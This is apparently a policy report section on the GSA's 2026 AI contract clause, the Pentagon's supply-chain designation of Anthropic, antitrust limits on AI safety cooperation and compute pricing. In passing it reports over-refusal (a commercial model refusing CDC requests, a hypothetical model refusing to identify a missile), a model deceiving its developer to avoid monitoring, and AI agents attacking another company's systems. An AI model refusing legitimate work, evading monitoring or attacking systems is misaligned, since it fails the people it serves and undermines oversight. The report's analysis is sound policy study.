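No company has to sell AI to the government, so a purchasing rule changes behaviour through money. A contract term that forbids safety limits lowers m, which in the earlier inequality is the amount a company gains in the market by being safer. If the contract is large enough, m becomes negative.

Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026) describes the GSA's March draft as part of a broader Trump administration effort to use contract terms to influence how companies design and govern AI. An agency can write such terms much faster than Congress can pass a law. The GSA issued its final clause as a "class deviation", a change to its own buying rules that took effect before formal rulemaking.

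Many agencies buy through standing contracts that the GSA negotiates. When the GSA changes the standard terms, sellers have 60 days to accept, according to Mondaq's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About To Start* (2026). The GSA rarely grants exceptions, and it can decline to extend the contract of a seller that hasn't accepted.

The terms can also affect companies that have no government contract. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for the conduct of the AI developer whose model it used, even though it had accepted the developer's standard terms online and couldn't negotiate them. Resellers as well as officials would therefore have asked developers to drop their limits.

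How far the effect spreads depends partly on whether a developer can sell different versions of its model. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns $40 million a year from government work and that a safety limit is worth $25 million a year in avoided lawsuits and private customers' trust. If the government won't accept the limit and the developer can sell only one version, it gains more by removing the limit for everyone. If it can make a separate government version for $5 million, it gains $60 million by removing the limit only for the government and keeping it for private customers.

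### The GSA clause from March to September

The GSA published drafts of its clause on March 6 and June 17, 2026, and issued the final text on September 28. The clause took effect on October 19. Four of its provisions could have affected safety limits.

| Provision | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to use the model for "any lawful Government purpose" | Included | Dropped | No reported return |
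| Ban on refusals based on the vendor's policies | Included | Dropped | No reported return |
| Precedence over the vendor's own terms | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an exception for other applicable law |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Vendor must make "commercial efforts" to follow them | Stricter and more detailed | Replaced by "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

The first three provisions reinforced each other. The licence in the GSA's March draft would have let the government use a model for anything lawful, the ban would have stopped the model from refusing, and the precedence rule would have overridden any vendor policy that conflicted with either. A vendor could have negotiated changes to the licence and the ban when an agency placed an order, but only with enough bargaining power to persuade the agency.

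The ban also applied only to "discretionary" policies, a term the draft did not define. New York will soon require large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. A developer chooses the limits in its framework but is then legally bound by them, so a vendor could not have been sure whether the ban covered them. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* also points out that developers build some safety behaviour into a model during training, and that this behaviour is difficult to separate out or switch off. The draft did not require retraining, so it was unclear what a vendor should do about a refusal that only retraining could remove.

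*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June draft dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the changes made after June and does not mention either being restored.

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the final clause keeps the precedence rule, so it still overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. But it drops the broad licence and the ban on refusals, so a policy against a dangerous use has much less to conflict with. Mondaq (2026) adds that the final text makes an exception for applicable law and regulation, which might protect a limit that a state law requires. An agency can still write "any lawful use" into a particular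 contract, as the Pentagon has done.

### Who objected, and what happened to "unbiased AI"

The phrase "unbiased AI principles" comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies guidance on carrying out the order.

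The first principle could help safety, because the GSA interpreted it in its March draft as requiring a model to admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. The second is riskier, because an official who dislikes a safety limit, such as a model's refusal to write abuse about an ethnic group, could call it ideological. Under the March draft, a vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have had to pay reasonable costs of removing its system.

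Trade associations objected to the drafts mostly for commercial reasons. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, called the March version too broad. The software association BSA said the June version's principles were infeasible, and ACT (2026), which represents app developers, asked the GSA not to override companies' commercial agreements. The data company Palantir wanted the whole rule withdrawn. Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected to the principles in a joint letter.

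The GSA says its revisions reflect this feedback. On August 3, PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower licence but asked for further changes. The final text then removed the list of principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". It also caps what a vendor pays for removing its system at 25 percent of the affected order's value.

FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* reports that the government can still ask vendors how they test for compliance with the principles, and can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thought the new wording left officials a little room to pressure vendors, but much less than before. The executive order also remains in force,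 and the GSA can't repeal it.

The GSA therefore reduced a perverse incentive before its clause took effect. This was easy to do because no vendor had yet rebuilt a product to comply and no official relied on the broad licence. But because the March draft never took effect, nobody can measure how many safety limits vendors would have removed under it. They might have accepted the clause, negotiated exceptions or stopped selling to the government.

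### Contract terms that favour safety

The final clause also gives vendors some reasons to make their models safer. According to MeriTalk, a vendor must give the government commercially reasonable means to oversee a model, intervene in its work and trace what it did. If a model works in several steps, such as searching for documents and then acting on them, officials must be able to see a summary of the recorded steps and an audit trail. This could help them notice when a model does something nobody asked it to do.

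A vendor must report a security incident that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering it. It must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. The March draft contained a similar duty alongside its ban on refusals, so the same contract would have required a vendor to report weaker guardrails and rewarded it for removing some of them. The government can also run its own safety tests and suspend use of a model at any time.

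These duties are narrower than those in the newer AI laws. New York's definition of a safety incident covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring. Under the GSA clause, a vendor would have to report such deception as a security incident only if it might affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The June draft would have covered more incidents, but the GSA narrowed the duty after companies complained that it was too broad.

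The data rules may also make it harder to fix safety problems. A vendor can't use government data to train or improve its models unless the contract expressly allows it. If an official's conversation with a model reveals a dangerous flaw, the vendor may not be able to train on that conversation to fix it. The government has good reasons for the rule, since its conversations may contain secrets or citizens' personal details. An agency could solve much of the problem by letting vendors use specific conversations for safety repairs after removing the sensitive parts.

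With the refusal ban gone, the final clause probably helps safety slightly, because the audit and notice duties are definite, while the test for ideological content does harm only if officials misuse it. This judgement could change if an agency suspends a model for refusing a dangerous request and calls the refusal ideological.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what can happen when a vendor keeps a limit that the buyer wants removed. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

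Anthropic's policy for military customers already allowed uses that its ordinary policy did not, including offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The two uses it prohibited were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can kill without a human deciding each attack. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy on the department and couldn't see directly how the department used its models.

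In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that a promise to act lawfully would not be enough, because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

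On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and to stop it from working with the department's contractors. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3.

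The designation was a much larger penalty than losing a contract. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred other contractors from using them in work for the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A vendor considering a similar limit would have to weigh the limit's benefits against the possible loss of private customers that also work for the department.

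### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, did not authorise the department's designation, that the department had not given Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also stressed that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

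On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, so Anthropic could win under one and lose under the other.

National Law Review (2026) explains how Sections 3252 and 4713 differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 covers "any person", and its list of acts ends with "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's motive didn't matter, because the statute concerns what a supplier does to a product's function.

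Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, since it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Courts often interpret a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. For example, if a museum bans visitors who "steal, maliciously damage or otherwise handle" the exhibits, a guard might not apply the rule to someone who catches a falling vase. Henderson warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction it disliked, even if the restriction was lawful and the contractor acted in good faith.

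Training a model to refuse dangerous tasks is one of the main ways to make it safer. If that training counts as manipulation under the majority's reading, a developer could create a supply chain risk by following its own safety framework. The government would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the second condition may not protect vendors much, because the court accepted Hegseth's decision to make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time.

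The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the penalty, because the department had kept working with the company through years of advocacy and acted only when Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term. If Lin is right, another vendor might be able to keep its limits and avoid the penalty by staying quiet. The perverse incentive is stronger if the D.C. Circuit is right, because the limits themselves then led to the penalty.

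On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The second designation stands until a court or Congress changes the result.

### The government's case

A commander has to know whether a system will work before relying on it in battle. Suppose a unit uses a model to interpret radar, and the model refuses to identify an incoming missile because the request resembles something its developer trained it to avoid. People could die before anyone found another way to identify it. Katsas worried at the appeals court hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lawfare reports that the government similarly argued that guardrails it didn't know about could endanger troops and civilians.

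Refusals sometimes get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, even though public health officials have good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit might not have time to wait for a vendor.

The second argument is that Congress and the president should decide which missions are allowed, because they answer to voters and courts can stop them when they break the law. A company's executives answer mainly to its owners. If five vendors each had their own list of forbidden missions, officials would have to plan around five policies that the vendors might later revise. The Pentagon has said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals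 Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it can still consistently object to a vendor having a veto.

The argument about democratic control is strong, but it supports buying from another vendor more clearly than it supports the designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department chose a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels. Ordinary termination would have kept the choice of missions with elected officials and harmed Anthropic much less.

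The reliability argument applies better to some limits than to others. A trained refusal can surprise a commander, but a contract term that bars using a model for autonomous killing can't make the model stop working. The government also worried that Anthropic might alter Claude while the military was using it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). But by August, Lin wrote, nobody disputed that Anthropic lacked the access to do this once Claude was inside a national security system. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

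The commander's need and the safety goal overlap, because a commander shouldn't trust a model to choose targets if it can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. A purchasing rule could serve both by making vendors disclose every refusal they deliberately trained into a model and letting the military test for others. Officials could then reject a model that didn't suit a mission without penalising the vendor elsewhere. Disclosure would not settle who should decide which missions are acceptable, and no test would find every unexpected refusal.

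Congress could also amend section 4713 to require a hostile motive, as section 3252 does. That would protect safety training done in good faith but make it harder to exclude a supplier whose well-meant changes made a weapon fail.

### Have vendors weakened their safeguards?

The best evidence that purchasing pressure changes a vendor's limits comes from Anthropic's negotiations with the department. The district court treated it as undisputed that the department asked the company to remove all its restrictions and that the company then agreed to eliminate most of them. In process tracing, a documented demand followed by a concession in the same negotiations is close to a "smoking gun". But the talks collapsed, so the concession is evidence of what Anthropic was willing to do, not of any change to a model in use. Some of the restrictions may also have done little for safety.

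Anthropic's government models were already less restricted than its commercial ones. Both had monitoring, but only the commercial system could intervene when it detected harmful activity. The government system recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see. This suggests that a developer can relax its safeguards for one customer without relaxing them for everyone, although much of the difference may be due to the secrecy of the work.

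The evidence about other vendors is weaker. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the company's concerns, but he did not identify any safeguard that a vendor had removed. Those vendors may have removed limits to win contracts, accepted the department's terms without changing their models, or never had such limits. Hegseth also had a reason to make Anthropic feel isolated.

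Henderson's warning about lawful restrictions is a prediction, as is the National Law Review's suggestion that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can send out updates. Some facts point the other way. Officials kept seeking a contract with Anthropic right after the designation, and by August they were discussing working together on its newer model, Mythos. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had risen to more than $900 billion since its exclusion. A rich developer with a model the government wants may be able to absorb losses from a safety limit that would ruin a smaller developer.

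A difference-in-differences study could test the prediction. Researchers would give the same dangerous requests to models from companies with and without defence contracts, using versions released before and after Hegseth's January order. If the order weakened safeguards, refusals should have fallen more in the defence contractors' models. Fewer refusals in the contractors' commercial versions would be especially worrying, because it would mean the effect had spread beyond the government. Outsiders could test those versions but not the classified ones, where the effect is likely to be largest.

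## Does competition law stop AI companies from cooperating on safety?

A developer that keeps a safety limit or spends longer on testing can lose business to one that doesn't, so developers may be more willing to be careful if their rivals agree to do the same. They can also help each other find dangers, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. The safety goal is for developers to warn one another about dangers, test models in comparable ways and, more controversially, hold back models that fail the tests. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is meant to stop rivals from making agreements at their customers' expense. Whether it prevents cooperation on safety depends on what the developers agree to do.

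### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts interpret Section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints. A company that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't violate Section 1, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone.

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less. If three bakeries agree to charge $5 a loaf, they can't defend themselves by showing that $5 is a fair price. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If the same bakeries shared a laboratory to check their flour for mould, a court would probably allow it.

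The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but companies also have to worry about lawsuits from state attorneys general, customers and rivals. Customers and rivals can normally claim three times their losses. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that private parties bring most antitrust suits.

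The European Union's main rule on agreements between companies, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, bans those whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If a regulator proves that an agreement's object is to restrict competition, it doesn't have to prove any effect. The article's examples include agreements to limit "technical development", which fairly describes an agreement to slow down AI. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Huijts, a competition lawyer, thinks AI companies could hold carefully structured talks on common safety standards, provided the results don't stop other companies from entering the market or growing.

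### Which kinds of cooperation are risky?

| Cooperation | Example | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Warning rivals about a prompt that makes models write malicious software | Low |
| Common test methods | Agreeing how to measure whether a model helps with pathogens | Low |
| Joint safety research | Paying together for work on detecting deception | Low, if each company still sets its own product plans |
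| Common release standards | Agreeing which tests a model must pass before release | Moderate, or high if the companies promise not to release models that fail |
| Agreement to slow development | Agreeing to limit the computing power used in training | High |

Sharing threat information is low-risk because it reveals little about how companies compete. An analysis on Mondaq compares it to the warnings that companies already exchange about hackers. But if a developer's email about a threat adds "so we are postponing our launch until March", rivals could use that to plan their own launches, and the email may become evidence of collusion.

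Felstead expects most joint testing and research to be lawful under the rule of reason. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Tests on unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix problems before release, but they could also reveal a rival's upcoming products.

Common release standards are harder to judge, because a company that helps write a standard can shape it to suit itself. In 1980, American steel companies recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to let builders run electrical wires through plastic pipes, which competed with steel ones. The proposal narrowly failed. The Supreme Court later upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies, although the association's code was officially about safety. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from a commentator's newsletter called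 AI Central, warns of a similar danger in AI, since a developer that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it.

### Why a joint slowdown is the riskiest

An agreement to develop models more slowly looks like an agreement to produce less, which courts ordinarily rule illegal outright. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if a court classifies a slowdown this way, no safety justification is likely to make it legal.

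In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety justification for restricting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that engineers who lowered their prices would do worse work and endanger the public. The Court held that the society couldn't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They could argue instead that safety is part of a model's quality, since customers prefer models that don't attack their servers, but they would still have to explain why each company couldn't offer that by itself.

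An invented example shows both the case for such an agreement and the reason for suspicion. Two developers each have a model ready to release. Three more months of testing would cost each developer $50 million but save it $100 million in avoided accidents. If only one waits, it also loses $400 million in sales to the other. Neither will wait alone, but each gains $50 million if they wait together. Now suppose that each also saves $300 million by postponing its next training run, while its customers keep paying for the older model. Waiting together would then earn each developer $250 million even if the tests prevented no accidents. A court that saw only the agreement could not easily tell whether the developers made it to prevent accidents or to put off the next training run.

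The legal risk also depends on how companies arrange a pause. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. Section 1 is unlikely to apply if each developer chooses on its own to pause, even under public pressure, without any understanding between them. If they sign a contract to pause, there is a considerable risk that a court would condemn it outright.

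In another version, each developer contracts separately with the same outside auditor, rather than with the other developers, and promises to pause when the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed a test. Felstead thinks the developers could at least argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion. They could point to sports leagues, whose members must agree on rules to have any games to sell. The last version is a pause required by law, which would not violate antitrust law.

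### The car makers' settlement of 1969

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced air pollution from cars.

In 1955 the companies agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging royalties, which looked public-spirited because it should have spread any good invention quickly. But the government said that they had also agreed not to install a device before a date they all accepted, and to limit publicity about their research. Under those terms, a company that invented a better device would have had little to gain, since it couldn't sell cleaner cars sooner than its rivals or publicize them.

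The complaint also alleged that the companies had agreed to tell California officials that they couldn't fit exhaust controls until the 1967 models. In 1964, according to the complaint, the state approved four devices made by outside firms, and this approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

The companies denied wrongdoing and settled within the year, so no court decided whether the accusations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from sharing confidential research on those controls. It also required them to license the shared patents to anyone without royalties. Several cities and states objected, partly because without a trial they had no finding of guilt to use in their own lawsuits.

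In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for a similar agreement. They had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the agreement. This time the companies admitted their part. The Commission also told them which parts of their cooperation had been lawful, such as designing a common filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid.

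The car makers were accused of delaying a safety improvement, while an AI slowdown would delay the dangerous product. That difference is real but could be hard to enforce. A new model may be both more capable and harder to misuse than the one it replaces, so an agreement to delay it would also delay the better safeguards. If developers also promised never to advertise their models as safer than their rivals', they would give up one of the main commercial reasons to build safer models.

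### Does legal uncertainty stop companies from cooperating?

Felstead claims frontier developers avoid deep cooperation because they fear legal costs and damage to their reputations. This would be a chilling effect, since he also thinks courts would probably allow most of that cooperation.

His evidence is mostly statements by companies and officials. In 2024 Anthropic told a US government agency that regulators should explain which kinds of safety coordination antitrust law permits. In 2000 the DOJ and the FTC acknowledged that companies may avoid useful collaborations because they perceive the law as hostile. Neither statement includes an example of a joint project that a company abandoned, and a company that asks for clearer rules may also hope for looser ones. This is weak evidence, known in process tracing as a "straw in the wind". A memo showing that a company's lawyers cancelled a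 joint test because of Section 1 would be much stronger.

The law became less clear in December 2024, when the DOJ and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. Frontier developers would have gained little from either. If three of five leading developers worked together, for example, only two would be left to compete with them.

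But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse everything outside the zones, and companies lost that guidance too. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to AI Central. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines and took comments until May. One submission proposed a safety zone for research collaborations with a market share of up to 25 percent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

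AI companies kept cooperating after December 2024, which suggests that the missing guidelines did not have a large effect. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that they had agreed to share safety information, and OpenAI and Anthropic ran their joint tests later that year. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) described reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The department's acting antitrust chief wouldn't comment on that project but said that his team monitored collaboration in AI.

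These examples show that AI companies do cooperate on safety, but clear guidelines might have led to more or deeper cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, for instance, they tested only public ones. Fear of antitrust law could explain that, but so could the wish to keep trade secrets from a rival. Nobody has measured how much of the companies' reluctance to cooperate comes from the law.

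### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

On September 12, 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Holland & Knight describes the part of the plan that raises antitrust questions. Developers in democratic countries would agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems by itself would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer went further. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI.

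Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support, such as mediation or antitrust waivers. He wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But the companies may have asked for more than that. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to carry out a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would threaten competition far more than a waiver for conversations, because it would let companies agree on limits.

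Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, told a Washington audience that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies stop competing with each other. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month earlier he had cited almost weekly model releases as evidence of healthy competition. A successful slowdown would make releases less frequent and so remove that evidence.

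Mondaq reports three other replies. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing law already deals with dangerous or defective products and contains no exemption for AI. Stanley Woodward, who heads the DOJ's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. The DOJ was reportedly considering guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

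OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, similarly said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they didn't need a waiver to talk about it. His account weakens the claim that competition law discourages safety cooperation, since frontier developers are the companies it is supposed to deter.

The officials' replies are convincing on warnings, tests and research, but they don't show that a joint slowdown would be legal. Kanter says the law permits legitimate safety work, but he excludes agreements to hold back models, which he compared to a cartel. Khan's answer also assumes that other laws make each company careful enough on its own. Someone who thinks liability is too weak to do this, and that only a joint slowdown would help, could accept everything the four officials said and still conclude that competition law blocks the most important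 step.

### Would a waiver shelter the leading companies?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that leading developers spend enormous sums because they fear being overtaken, and that a slowdown would let them spend less without falling behind. It compares Amodei's outside evaluators to the published price lists of early railways, which helped cartels catch members who secretly offered discounts. An evaluator who checks that every developer keeps to a limit makes the limit more credible, whether its purpose is safety or profit.

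Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

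Who gains from a slowdown depends on which companies it binds. If only the three most advanced developers limited themselves, smaller ones could catch up. If the limits also applied to any developer that reached the same level, or if passing the tests cost more than a small company could afford, the leaders would keep their positions. The terms of the agreement matter more here than Amodei's motives, and nobody has published terms detailed enough to judge.

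### Comparing the repairs

| Repair | What it would cover | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Business-review letter | One described project, such as a joint testing programme | Other projects, and suits by states or private parties |
| Policy statement like the one from 2014 | Technical warnings, and perhaps test methods | Release dates and the pace of development; private suits |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing under a contract, and the work of standards bodies | Limits on selling or releasing products |
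| Statutory safe harbour | Whatever Congress writes into it, including protection from private suits | Anything outside its definitions |

A business-review letter is the easiest option to try, because it needs no new law. Companies describe a plan to the DOJ, which replies that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. The department can still change its mind later. Felstead suggests that frontier developers may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. Woodward's offer of a meeting should reduce that worry, since a company could gauge the likely answer before asking formally.

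A policy statement would help many companies at once. In April 2014 the DOJ and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the digital signatures of malicious software and left out prices, output and business plans. A version for AI could cover ways around safeguards, reports of dangerous behaviour and methods of testing for it. Courts don't have to follow such a statement, but Mondaq notes that they can find it persuasive, even in private lawsuits.

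The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984 to encourage joint research, already covers much safety work. It guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture by its effects. If the companies notify the DOJ and the FTC, it also limits damages to the actual loss, so a plaintiff who lost $100 million could claim that amount instead of $300 million. But it doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product, or most exchanges of information about prices and sales. It protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

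A statutory safe harbour would give the most certainty, because it would bind courts and private plaintiffs as well as officials. Congress created one for cyber threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for AI companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The exemption would clearly protect a warning about a dangerous flaw, but it might not cover a promise to stop training a model. A company that wanted to limit competition would have a strong incentive to claim that such a promise counted as "assistance". The institute would therefore let the DOJ and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

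The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts anonymously about this choice. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance or review letters would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. Another thought the 1978 engineers' case might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and the panel is not a representative sample, but the panelists had no obvious reason to favour guidance, and their answers are close to those of the four officials. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that developers can already do more joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

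For warnings, tests and research, a policy statement is the best place to start. It would reduce any chilling effect while leaving customers protected against cartels. It would not be enough for a joint slowdown, because guidance cannot make an illegal agreement legal. If a slowdown is needed, a law requiring it would avoid the antitrust problem and bind developers that refused to join voluntarily. Legislators, rather than the companies that stood to profit from it, would decide how long it lasted and whom it covered. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for such legislation in November. But Congress might take years to act, and developers that think the danger is only months away will still want permission to make their own agreement first.

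## Do rules that change the price and supply of computing power increase risk?

Competition law may stop developers from agreeing to use less computing power, but governments already affect how much developers use through rules on its price and who may buy it. Most of these rules are meant to attract investment or to keep advanced chips from rival countries. The safety goal is for safety research to keep pace with work on making models more capable. An outsider could roughly check this from the share of a developer's computing power that goes to safety research.

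### What developers pay for, and which rules change the price

To get computing power, a developer must either secure specialised chips, buildings and electricity or rent capacity from a cloud company that has them. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to the research group Epoch AI. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier.

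The largest US tax rule that affects these prices lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* explains that this write-off had been shrinking since 2023 and would have ended in 2027, but a 2025 law made it permanent at 100 percent. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation expects the change to cost $362.7 billion over ten years, a figure Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) quoted in a letter to the committee. The estimate covers all industries, not just AI.

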